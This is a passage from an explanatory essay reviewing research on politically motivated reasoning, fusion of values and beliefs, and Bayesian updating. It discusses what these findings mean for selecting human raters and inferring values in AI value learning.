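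Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer this objection with a panel of 2,355 people chosen at random to represent the American population. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel would be representative enough. Each person read the same four numbers that Kahan had used, presented as figures about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

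People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the results even leaned the other way. Political fit was worth 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among those above it, although this difference could be due to chance. (The study split people at the median, so "average" here means the middle of the sample.)

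This is the strongest test of the numeracy claim so far, with twice Kahan's sample and four more topics, and it should count for more than the earlier successes. It also supports the claim about political sides. The bias was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for people's prior beliefs about the topic, so prior belief does not seem to explain all of it. But a survey measures prior belief imprecisely, and some of the remaining bias could reflect beliefs that it missed.

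The bias towards congenial answers doesn't appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some politicians promoted as a treatment. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on all of them. These topics were bitterly contested, so it isn't obvious why Kahan's account would apply to handguns but not to masks. On some topics, people on both sides did much better when the correct answer went one way than the other, which again looks like an effect of shared expectations.

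The failure of the numeracy claim removes an argument for Kahan's theory. Kahan took the greater bias of skilled reasoners as a sign that identity-protective cognition is a sensible use of their abilities, given what they stand to lose. The remaining evidence from these tables is that people's political side affects how they read figures, which other theories predict as well as his.

The difference also matters for choosing raters. If Kahan had been right, hiring more skilled raters would have made political bias worse. On Stagnaro's results, skilled raters are worth hiring because they are more accurate whichever side the facts favour. But across the five topics, skill did not reduce the gap between congenial and uncongenial answers, so developers would still need raters from more than one side, or some other way to correct for the bias.

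### Motive or difficulty

The table is hard to read, and many people may fall back on their politics because they can't work out the answer. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this by making the problem easier. They ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, each with about 1,000 people, using invented figures on whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and punishment, and compared high and low scorers.

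Everyone saw the same problem twice. In the first experiment, the second attempt came with a paragraph explaining the calculation and giving the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63% across all versions, including a neutral one about skin cream, but the political bias shrank only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages inside the table, next to the original numbers. The share of correct answers on the prayer-room problem was:

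| | Numbers only, answer suits their views | Numbers only, answer goes against them | With percentages, answer suits their views | With percentages, answer goes against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | 64% | 31% | 64% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism | 66% | 47% | 87% | 74% |

The gap fell from 33 points to 2 among people with high scores, and from 19 points to 13 among people with low scores. Highly numerate people were again no more biased than others in either experiment.

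The paragraph in the first experiment already contained the same percentages. Participants only had to find the two numbers and compare them, but apparently many didn't bother. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that people rely on their existing views when working out the answer takes effort, and drop them when the answer is obvious. A wrong answer in an online survey has no consequences for participants, so they may not think even a small effort is worthwhile.

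This experiment had no group that saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because participants in the first experiment also had a second attempt and their bias barely changed. But they were different people, and a comparison within one experiment would be more convincing.

Making a problem easier does not always reduce the bias, either. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others that used simpler numbers, such as 20 against 10 in one row and 15 against 15 in the other. People gave more correct answers, but most of the bias remained. Gustafsson thinks this is because participants still had to realise that they should compare proportions. Ballarini and Sloman had some success by showing students the competing interpretations before they answered. Among the more numerate students,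 the gap between congenial and uncongenial problems fell from 25 points to 3, and accuracy rose. The gap also fell among the less numerate, but mostly because they now got nearly every problem wrong.

These results count against a strong version of the motive theory, on which people are determined to reach their side's conclusion whatever the figures show. Most people with high authoritarianism scores accepted an unwelcome answer once they could see the percentages. The results are compatible with a weaker version, based on Kunda's view that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it. On that view, printed percentages leave them very little to build a case with, while figures that are harder to interpret leave them more.

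Prior beliefs can also affect people's answers when a problem is difficult. A person who can't solve it might guess that the figures show whatever she already thinks is true, even if she doesn't want it to be true. Something like this seems to have happened with the skin cream in the first experiment. Across both attempts, people with high authoritarianism scores were right 68% of the time when the cream worked and only 36% when it made rashes worse, presumably because they expected a skin cream to help. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate motives from prior beliefs. They add that the prior beliefs must come largely from motivated reasoning, for example through people's choice of news, but their experiments provide no evidence for this.

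They have better grounds for calling the answers mistakes, because the question was what the figures showed, and a person's opinion of prayer rooms has no bearing on that. Developers could reduce these mistakes by showing raters the relevant comparison instead of putting it in a set of instructions. This is possible only when a calculation settles the question, and raters who have to judge whether a handgun ban would work in their own city have no such calculation to check.

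## The view that values and beliefs are held as one

Kunda and Kahan both describe a wish or a loyalty that acts on a separate belief, but some researchers doubt that values and beliefs are so distinct. People who think the death penalty is wrong usually also think it fails to deter murder and that courts sometimes execute the innocent. On this fusion view, such a person has a single attitude against the death penalty, which she expresses as a moral opinion when asked what is right and as a factual one when asked what works.

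### Moral judgements that shift factual estimates

Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people often escape a moral dilemma by changing their view of the facts. They surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. They asked how wrong each policy was regardless of its consequences, and then what its consequences would be. On all four topics, people who thought a policy was more wrong in itself also expected it to do more harm and less good.

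The same thing happened with an invented case, in which pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several people. Those who thought it wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more pain. Everyone had read the same short story, so these differences can't have come from reading different newspapers.

These are only correlations, and some people may have judged a policy wrong because they expected bad results, despite the question's instructions. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes an experiment that Liu and Ditto ran to address this problem. Participants gave their views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay that called it either moral or immoral in itself. Neither essay mentioned harms or benefits. People who read the essay against the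 death penalty came to see it as more immoral, less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. The other essay had the opposite effect.

This is good evidence that a moral argument can change a factual belief, though it leaves some doubt about how. An essay on the wrongness of killing might remind readers of wrongful executions without mentioning any. Participants who answered the same questions twice could also have guessed what the researchers expected. On his Cultural Cognition Project website, Kahan welcomed the results and noted that the link between moral and factual views was stronger among conservatives. Liu and Ditto called that difference modest, and the link was also clear among liberals.

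Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, found a similar effect in six studies of how people judge parents. They gave 1,500 participants six stories they had written about children left unattended, according to UC Irvine's *Our assessment of parents is more informed by moral judgment than actual risks* (2016). The parent's reason for being away ranged from an accident to meeting a lover. The more participants disapproved of the reason, the more danger they thought the child was in, and they thought the danger was least when the parent had not meant to leave. According to the researchers, quoted in WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016), people think that leaving a child alone is "immoral and therefore dangerous".

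If anything, a planned absence should be safer than an accidental one. As Newsday's *Where are their parents?* points out, a parent who leaves on purpose can go over the safety rules and make sure the child has a phone. But this doesn't apply to the comparison between two planned absences, where participants could reasonably have guessed that a parent who leaves a child to meet a lover is careless in other ways too.

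Participants might also have used the danger scale to express disapproval. The researchers checked this by letting some of them rate the mother's conduct separately, expecting this to lower their danger ratings. Harriman and Ashbach report in an article for the University of California that disapproval instead raised the danger ratings even more. Parents who had left their child involuntarily still received an average of 3.05 on a 10-point scale of wrongness, perhaps because the thought of a child in danger makes any parent look bad. If so, beliefs about danger also affect moral judgments, as well as being affected by them.

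A 2016 post on the economics blog Econlib suggests that people who don't know the risk to a child answer an easier question instead, which is how badly the parent behaved. Someone could do that without wanting the child to be in danger, or wanting to believe it.

### Asking about values first

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, ran a related test without trying to change anyone's values. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans on six topics, including migration, abortion and eating meat. One group of 375 people rated how likely six factual claims were to be true, such as that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour. Another group of 385 first said how much they agreed with a moral statement on each topic, such as that people should be allowed to migrate freely.

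People on the left and right differed by 0.27 points on a five-point scale when the researchers asked only about facts, and by 0.47 points when they asked about values first. The increase of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the true increase could be small, but the result also held when the researchers grouped people by party or by their vote in 2016. Participants received no new information between the two sets of questions, so that can't explain the wider gap.

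Two other predictions failed. The overall spread of beliefs hardly changed, and the effect was no larger on topics where values varied more. Barron and colleagues think that people moved towards the typical view of their own political side, a pattern that fits Kahan's account at least as well as it fits fusion. Participants could also tell from the moral questions that they were taking a political survey. Nobody paid them for accurate answers, so some may have given their side's answer without changing their minds.

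In either case, developers who ask raters for a moral opinion before a factual one could widen the raters' disagreement about the facts.

### Beliefs that people think they ought to hold

People sometimes openly approve of bias, although Kunda thought they have to hide their own bias from themselves because they believe in being objective. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) gave each of 839 American adults one of six stories in which the evidence favoured one belief and a moral consideration favoured another. In one story, the police find cocaine in the college room of Adam's old friend John, who asks Adam to believe it isn't his. Adam then learns that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers.

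Participants first estimated what probability of John's innocence an advanced AI would give if it had all of Adam's information but no loyalty to John. They then gave the range of estimates that the evidence allowed, for the AI and for Adam, and finally said what Adam ought to believe. Across three studies, people often thought someone in Adam's position should be more optimistic than the evidence suggested.

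Cusimano and Lombrozo found two reasons for this. People sometimes lower the standard of evidence for a morally good belief, so Adam needs less proof than a stranger would to conclude that John is innocent. They also sometimes recommend a belief while admitting that the evidence for it is too weak, because they think loyalty matters more.

This attitude seems to be common. In the doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) reports that most participants approved of letting goals other than accuracy, especially moral ones, influence factual beliefs. Those who disapproved of social and emotional bias showed no self-serving bias in their own judgements, while those who approved of it did. But even people who said they cared only about evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral reason to like its conclusion.

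If people endorse a bias, correcting it could mean overriding something they value. A system that kept reminding Adam of the odds against John would be more accurate than Adam wants to be. But none of the six stories involves a public policy, and someone who thinks friends deserve the benefit of the doubt may not think gun laws do. People can also approve of a belief without wanting every decision to rest on it. For example, a newlywed may feel he ought to expect his marriage to last and still want his lawyer to plan for a divorce.

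### Belief as a source of satisfaction

Economists have a way to write down the idea that people value some beliefs for their own sake. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole are among the best-known economists to have developed it. A person may enjoy thinking that she is generous, or that her future will be good, whether or not it is true. In a standard utility function, only outcomes matter. These economists add a term for the belief itself:

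U = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome) + satisfaction from the belief

The first term uses the probabilities that the evidence supports. The belief still affects this term, because people act on what they believe and a mistaken belief can lead to a worse outcome.

A simple version shows how the two terms compete. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports and p the probability that the person believes. Suppose that an error costs c × (p − q)², and that the person gains b × p from believing the claim. Then:

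U = b × p − c × (p − q)²

This is highest when p = q + b/2c. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a handgun ban would cut crime, but a resident finds the idea unpleasant (b = −0.4). If c is 1, the belief that suits him best is 40%. If errors matter ten times as much to him (c = 10), it is 58%. If errors hardly matter to him, the formula puts his belief at zero. Kunda's evidence suggests that people have less freedom than this to believe what suits them, so a realistic model would also need a penalty for ignoring evidence.

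A resident who has seen weaker evidence (q = 40%) and doesn't mind what is true (b = 0) would also believe 40%. The two residents give the same answer, but only the first one's belief depends on what he would like to be true. His distaste for the idea is a preference about what to believe, not about what happens, so a value learner would be wrong to treat it as a wish for more crime.

Some benefits do not seem to sway people's beliefs. Barron and colleagues told another group in advance that, for each topic, they would divide $3 between themselves and a charity. This gave them a financial reason to play down any belief that called for generosity, but on average their beliefs did not shift. Barron and colleagues suggest that people care more about their identity than about a small sum. Many people may also have needed no excuse to keep the money, since a large share of those in the study gave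 less than a dollar anyway.

### Goals in the form of predictions

The most direct argument that values and beliefs are held as one comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and tries to reduce the error. A related theory, active inference, extends this to action. If you predict that you will be warm and you feel cold, you can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by putting on a jumper. On this theory, wanting to be warm is a kind of prediction that you will be warm, so goals and beliefs have the same form.

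Jan Kulveit (2018) argues in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that in this model it is "hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs from motivations, because motivations affect behaviour only through a complicated world model full of beliefs. Someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may bring them about through their actions, because this makes the prediction come true. A value-learning system that inferred goals from behaviour would conclude that this person wanted to fail.

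Kulveit also doubts that we can always extend people's values to situations their model of the world doesn't cover, because there may be no clear answer about what they would want in them. And a person's preferences may largely reflect a wish to have preferences that fit with other people's, an idea that resembles Kahan's view of beliefs. If so, it could be easier to learn values from a whole group than from one member.

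The post presents all this as a best guess by someone with no formal training in neuroscience. In the discussion on LessWrong, Kulveit gave a 95% chance that predictive processing is right about perception, but only 60% that active inference is a basic mechanism of the mind. Kulveit was also unsatisfied with how Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, explains goals, and gave that explanation a 10% chance of being complete. Kulveit's own model accounts for goals by adding a special sort of prediction, such as the prediction that one will not be hungry.

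These special predictions bring back much of the distinction that the theory was supposed to remove. A hungry person who predicts that she will not be hungry keeps the prediction when her stomach shows it is wrong, and she eats. But she drops an ordinary prediction, such as that there is beer in the fridge, when she opens the door and finds none.

The person who expects to fail is a harder case, because her prediction seems to function as both a belief and a value. One could still check whether she stops undermining herself when good evidence makes her more hopeful. If she does, the prediction was mainly a belief.

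A critic in the same discussion argued that some versions of active inference can exactly reproduce ordinary planning, which keeps probabilities and values separate, so choosing between the two theories would be partly a matter of taste. The critic also thought people are too curious to fit active inference well, since an agent that mainly wanted accurate predictions would tend to avoid anything new.

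### One state or two

Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* quotes Liu and Ditto as writing that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve". Their experiments support the first grade of fusion, in which values influence beliefs. Liu and Ditto changed people's moral judgements and observed a change in those people's factual beliefs, a method that treats the two as separate. Their explanation also requires separate parts, since it is that beliefs, feelings and goals adjust to one another until they fit together, and that factual beliefs adjust the most because moral reactions are harder to change.

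A defender of the third grade, the view that there is only one mental state, can reply that the separation comes from the questionnaire. A thermometer marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit gives two readings of one temperature, and both rise when it warms. Similarly, the essay on capital punishment might have changed a single attitude that people reported on two scales, and the experiment can't rule this out.

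But if that were right, the two readings could never differ. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants could say what the evidence showed about John and, separately, what loyalty required Adam to believe. In experiments discussed later, many people accept a correction without changing their opinion of the policy, which is an even clearer problem for the reply.

The reply is more convincing for some individual statements. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use "factualization" to mean building factual-sounding justifications for a moral judgement. If "that child was in terrible danger" is only a way of condemning the mother, there is no factual belief to correct. Researchers could test this by asking how many children out of 10,000 would come to harm in the same situation. Someone who gives a tiny number and still insists on "terrible danger" is probably expressing disapproval.

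Decision theory offers a more general version of the reply. In the form developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, a person's preferences don't always fix one set of probabilities and values. Suppose we measure values so that the person's overall prospects score zero. We can then replace each probability P and value V with:

P′ = P × (1 + cV)

V′ = V / (1 + cV)

Here c can be any number small enough to keep 1 + cV positive. With c = 0.5, the following two descriptions fit the same preferences:

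| | Probability, first description | Value, first description | Probability, second description | Value, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime falls | 50% | +1 | 75% | +0.67 |
| Crime rises | 50% | −1 | 25% | −2 |

The first person is unsure what will happen and cares equally about good and bad results. The second is optimistic but dreads a rise in crime. They would still rank every prospect in the same order, because V′ always rises when V does.

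On its own, this is the second grade of fusion, in which the data can't separate values from beliefs. It becomes the third grade only if nothing besides preferences could settle which description is correct. That is hard to believe about people, who also say how likely they think things are, show surprise, and change their minds when they see evidence. For example, the optimist should be more surprised than the other person if crime goes up.

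### Lewis on desire as belief

David Lewis's argument, mentioned earlier, is against a different kind of fusion, in which desires are beliefs about what is good. Suppose the strength of Ana's desire for a handgun ban always equals the probability she gives to the claim that the ban is good. In the decision theory Lewis used, how much she wants the ban depends on what she expects if it passes, so learning that it has passed doesn't change the strength of her desire. Her probability that the ban is good must then stay the same too, so she can't learn anything about whether the ban is good from the fact that it passed, whatever else she knows.

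No ordinary set of beliefs can satisfy this condition. Suppose Ana starts with four equally likely possibilities: the ban passes and is good, it passes and is bad, it fails and is good, or it fails and is bad. Learning that it passed would leave the probability that it is good at 50%. Now suppose she learns only that the last possibility is false. The ban is good in two of the remaining three, so the probability is 67%. If she then learned that the ban had passed, two possibilities would remain and the probability would fall to 50%. This would change her belief that the ban is good but could not change her desire for it, so the belief and the desire can't be the same thing.

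Lewis's argument requires desire and belief to match exactly, however much a person learns. Defenders of the idea can avoid this objection by loosening the match or using a different decision theory. The argument also applies only to beliefs about what is good, so it doesn't refute the fusion in Liu and Ditto's research or in active inference. Liu and Ditto studied beliefs about what an act would cause, such as whether executions deter murder, and active inference equates a goal with the prediction that something will happen.

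## The view that different information and prior beliefs are enough

People who want only the truth can still disagree, because they start from different priors, trust different sources or have seen different facts. Some researchers argue that this could account for much of the evidence for motivated reasoning. In their view, members of a group share beliefs largely because they read and trust the same people.

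### How honest readers stay apart

Ana and Ben, the two hypothetical raters who both want less crime, held very different beliefs about the handgun ban. They could have reached those beliefs without any motivated reasoning. Suppose both start at 50%, and a university study then reports that bans cut crime. Ana thinks the university's researchers are right about such questions 80% of the time. To her, the report is four times as likely if bans work as if they don't, so she moves to 80%. Ben remembers the university withdrawing a badly flawed study and thinks its researchers are right only 60% of the time. To him, the report is 1.5 times as likely if bans work, so he moves to 60%.

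Next, a newspaper reports that bans fail. Ben thinks the newspaper is right 80% of the time, and Ana thinks 60%.

| Belief that the ban cuts crime | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before either report | 50% | 50% |
| After the study | 80% | 60% |
| After the newspaper report | 73% | 27% |

Both read the same two reports and applied Bayes' rule correctly. Each report moved them in the same direction, but they still ended up far apart. If Ben had thought the researchers were right only 40% of the time, their study would have lowered his belief to 40%.

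More evidence might not change people's beliefs. If Ben decides that the university would announce the same conclusion whatever the data showed, his likelihood ratio for its studies is 1, and a hundred more studies wouldn't change his mind. Most people can't check crime statistics or climate models, so their beliefs about these subjects depend heavily on whom they trust.

### What the standard experiments change

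*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two designs behind most of the experimental evidence, including the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues. In the first, outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome result, as in the experiments on capital punishment and handguns. In the second, party cues, they describe the same information as coming from or supported by either the participant's own party or the other one.

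Either design isolates the effect of a wish only if switching the result or the label changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue that this condition often fails. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but a treatment can still change two things at once.

Outcome switching can change how surprising a study is as well as how welcome it is. Someone who opposes the handgun ban usually also expects it to fail, so a study showing that it works is both unwelcome and surprising, and the surprise is a reason to suspect the study. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives a numerical example with imaginary climate sceptics. They think that only 5% of climate studies are any good, that a good study would almost certainly find no climate change (99%), and that a bad one would probably find climate change (95%). By Bayes' rule,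 they should give a study that calls climate change a hoax a 51% chance of being good, and a study that finds climate change real less than a 0.1% chance. They would be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs even though they rate studies by their conclusions.

People who reason like this can discover their mistakes, though very slowly, contrary to Ditto's objection that they never can. In another of Coppock's examples, sceptics who give climate change a 1% chance of being real read a report that the earth is warming. They think scientists would be almost as likely to write the report if climate change were not real, so they raise their estimate only to 1.01%.

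Prior beliefs can also cause errors of reasoning that have nothing to do with wishes. People are more likely to accept a faulty argument if they believe its conclusion, even if it's one nobody cares about, such as "roses are living things". This could explain some of the mistakes on the handgun table, though most of the bias that Stagnaro and colleagues found remained after they allowed for prior beliefs.

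A party label also gives voters information, as Ditto conceded. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that a voter who supports a bill more when her party backs it may have inferred something about the bill, may have changed her view to protect her party identity, or may only be showing support without having changed her view.

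Newer evidence somewhat supports the first reading. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, while getting them to think harder did not. People who know what a policy does have less to infer from who supports it. But policy details could also make it harder to justify following the party, so the result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

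### Climate change and trust in scientists

Democrats in the United States tend to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. Druckman and McGrath argue that many Republicans may not find the scientists credible. Fewer than half of Americans have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, and people who suspect scientists of wanting a particular policy have a reason to discount what they say. This account differs from a popular explanation, which is that Republicans reject the science because it contradicts what they already think.

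The two explanations often predict the same data. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending their opinion, or they may have trusted climate scientists less to begin with. People who are sure that the climate is warming also tend to avoid conservative media later. They could be protecting their belief or looking for reliable news.

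People can also be open to evidence and still go wrong. Druckman and McGrath cite research in which people of all political views believed more strongly in climate change on unusually warm days, which are very poor evidence for it. In another study, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change.

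Druckman and McGrath claim only that there is little clear evidence of motivated reasoning on this topic, not that it is rare. They describe one of the few experiments that tried to change people's goals. Participants read about an American energy law, and some expected to have to justify their position on it. Party endorsements had no effect on these people, whereas the others supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. If people followed the endorsements only because they trusted their party, it is not obvious why expecting to justify their position would make them stop. However, this expectation may have made them pay more attention to the facts about the law, and some of the others may have been showing support for their party rather than giving their real opinion.

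The sceptics also disagree about what counts as honest reasoning. Druckman and McGrath say that someone who wants to be accurate may discount a report because of its source, but not because its conclusion contradicts her belief on the same question. Coppock's climate sceptics discount reports that contradict their beliefs, yet they break no rule of probability. Whether they are biased therefore depends partly on which definition of honest reasoning one accepts.

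### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

One way to avoid these problems is to measure a person's prior, calculate what she should believe after seeing the evidence, and compare that with what she does believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, did this with 501 American adults recruited online. Participants rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Half the statements would favour Democrats if true, and half would favour Republicans. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they rated all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%.

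Participants also took a seven-question test of analytic thinking, meaning the ability to override an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with higher scores came closer to the Bayesian answer, with a correlation of −.20 between score and distance from it. A second study with 1,004 people found −.18. These small correlations shrank to −.06 and −.07 when the researchers measured distance as a ratio instead of a difference. Less analytic people tended to respond more to signals that went against their party. More analytic people responded relatively more to signals that suited their party, which mostly offset that tendency and brought them closer to the unbiased answer. The result agrees with the later failure of Kahan's claim that skill makes political bias worse.

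In the second study, participants had to estimate for themselves how reliable the signals were, and the researchers used each person's estimate to calculate what that person should believe. For example, someone who starts at 70% and sees TRUE should move to about 90% if she thinks the signals are right 80% of the time, but only to 74% if she thinks they are right 55% of the time. On average, people moved less than their own estimates required, whichever party the signal favoured.

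These two studies are good evidence that people can combine a prior with new evidence without much political bias, but weaker evidence about how people judge the new evidence itself. Participants in the first study were told how reliable the signals were. The second study used people's own estimates to set the standard for judging them, so a wish that distorted someone's estimate would have distorted the standard too. A one-word signal also gives people much less to argue with than a research paper does. Tappin and colleagues add that none of the statements concerned an entrenched dispute such as gun control, where bias may be stronger.

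### Persuasion in parallel

If opposed groups gave new evidence the same likelihood ratio, they would move in the same direction and still disagree, like the two residents who each doubled their odds. The political scientist Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that this is roughly what happens. The book brings together 23 survey experiments in which some people received persuasive information, such as a newspaper article or a summary of research, and others did not. The information typically moved opinion about five percentage points in its direction, and between a third and a half of that effect remained ten days later.

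In one experiment, participants read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a 14.5% flat tax, or read nothing. They then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Coppock and two co-authors ran it with 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. The article raised average support by:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
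|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Everyone moved towards Paul's position, but "similar amounts" overstates how close the shifts were. Online, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance, and the article left the two parties about 0.6 points further apart. Coppock accepts that effects sometimes differ between groups but thinks the differences are rarely large enough to matter politically.

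The experiments give much stronger grounds for doubting that unwelcome information backfires, meaning that it makes people more confident in the view it challenges. Several well-known studies had reported this effect, and it became a common argument against correcting false beliefs. But Coppock found no backfire in any of the 23 experiments, and he cites work by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty factual corrections and also found none. Other studies have found exceptions. In one, three of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change reduced Republicans' support for it. Druckman and McGrath note that almost all the backfire results in climate research are about support for policies, and that people may exaggerate their opposition if they think politicians will read the poll.

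The failure of the backfire claim doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone who gives unwelcome evidence half the weight it deserves will still move towards it. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the book, the political scientist Andrew Little said it was a mistake to think that motivated reasoning leads to backfire, and suggested that such reasoning may instead be why the two sides don't converge. Coppock had also conceded in the earlier draft that parallel movement can't show whether people are reasoning from motives or from honest priors.

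Coppock's claim also excludes messages about which groups support a policy. These often push people in opposite directions, and other participants in the discussion doubted that much real political communication lacks them. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also concludes that earlier research does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable, but finds that evidence has less effect in a hostile setting.

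### Where priors and trust come from

Defenders of the motivated reasoning account can reply that the sceptics have only shown that the motive acted earlier. Ben discounts the university's study because he distrusts the university, but he may distrust it because his friends do. If group loyalty produced his prior beliefs and his sense of whom to trust, even a perfectly Bayesian response to today's study would reflect that loyalty.

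Motivated reasoning may have shaped people's prior beliefs, but the experiments can't establish this, because they measure the beliefs people already hold, not where those beliefs came from. The pattern of the beliefs is better evidence. If people had simply seen different information, we would have no particular reason to expect their errors to favor their own party. Yet partisans tend to think the economy does better under their side, and when they have to accept an awkward fact, they often interpret it in a way that is less damaging to their party. During the Iraq war, for example, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they then disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found the weapons.

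On one version of this reply, supporters of a party think like its press secretary, whose job is to defend a conclusion chosen in advance. A good press secretary can't ignore well-known facts, so the theory predicts that partisans will accept clear evidence. The theory also explains why they may believe alarming claims they would prefer to be false, such as that crime is out of control, if those claims help their side's case.

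The sceptics can answer that partisans get these interpretations from politicians and news outlets they trust. That does not explain why they trust sources that are so plainly slanted. Someone who cares about accuracy might trust those sources because they share her values and seem less likely to deceive her, but she should still allow for the slant.

An experiment described by Druckman and McGrath is harder for the sceptics to explain. People who favour free markets found evidence of climate change more credible when they read about it alongside geoengineering, a technological response that fits their values better than regulation does. A solution's appeal is not evidence that the problem exists, but the mention of geoengineering could have made the source seem less hostile to markets and so more trustworthy.

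### Values intact, beliefs mistaken

If different information and priors are enough, value learning is easier than it would be if Kunda or Kahan were right. Ben's values would be intact, and his error would be in a belief that developers could measure and, in principle, correct. They could ask raters what they expect a policy to do and how far they trust the relevant sources, much as Tappin and colleagues did in their second study. They could then estimate what each rater would choose with better information.

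Even then, beliefs would still depend partly on values. Druckman and McGrath say that people judge a source's trustworthiness partly by whether it seems to share their goals or values. Someone who values the freedom to carry a gun may therefore trust a gun owners' magazine and come to doubt that the ban would work, without wanting it to fail. This is the first grade of fusion, in which values influence beliefs without motivated reasoning. Developers could still estimate her belief if they knew which sources she trusts, but they would get it wrong if they assumed that her values had no bearing on it.

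Correcting a belief is also harder than measuring it. Suppose developers show Ben a summary of the university's research and he still opposes the ban. They might wrongly conclude that he values the freedom to carry, when he has just given little weight to a source he distrusts. Before inferring anything about his values, they would need to check whether the summary changed what he expects the ban to do.

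## Can a motive be told apart from a prior belief?

When Ben gives the university's study little weight, he may honestly doubt the university, or he may want the study to be wrong. Bayes' rule can describe both cases, and writing them out shows why experiments have had trouble telling them apart.

### What sets the likelihood ratio

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, sets out the dispute as a diagram. In each version of it a person multiplies her prior odds by a likelihood ratio. The versions differ in how she arrives at that ratio:

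| | What the likelihood ratio depends on |
|---|---|
| Honest updating | Criteria that lead towards the truth, such as the quality of a study's methods |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the evidence fits what she already believes |
| Politically motivated reasoning | Whether accepting the evidence would keep her beliefs in line with her group's |

Bayes' theorem covers only the multiplication of prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so requiring people to judge evidence by truth-related criteria goes beyond the theorem. Kahan accepts that judging evidence by one's existing beliefs can be sensible when a mistake would matter less than the effort of checking the evidence properly. But like Ditto, he objects that judging evidence this way keeps people from correcting their mistakes.

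Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for political motivation. If group loyalty has shaped what a person believes, evidence that suits her group will also fit her beliefs. Kahan looks for cases where the two explanations predict different things. One is an unfamiliar topic such as nanotechnology. People have no beliefs about it to confirm, but experiments have found that they still split along political lines after reading about it. Another is the geoengineering experiment, in which reading about geoengineering made evidence of climate change more credible to people who favour free markets but less credible to people who distrust them. The reading gave neither group a new prior about the climate, so confirmation bias doesn't predict the change.

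These results are evidence against an explanation based on a simple form of confirmation bias. They are weaker evidence against the broader view that honest priors alone can explain them, because someone who has never heard of nanotechnology may still have beliefs about new technologies and the companies that sell them.

Kahan thinks the best experiments keep the evidence the same and change what is at stake for the person judging it. In one, he and two colleagues showed people a scientist with excellent credentials and asked whether he was an expert on a subject such as global warming. Half read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. People were much more likely to call him an expert if he took the position common among people who shared their values. But the objection to outcome switching applies here too, since changing the scientist's position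 also changes how plausible he sounds.

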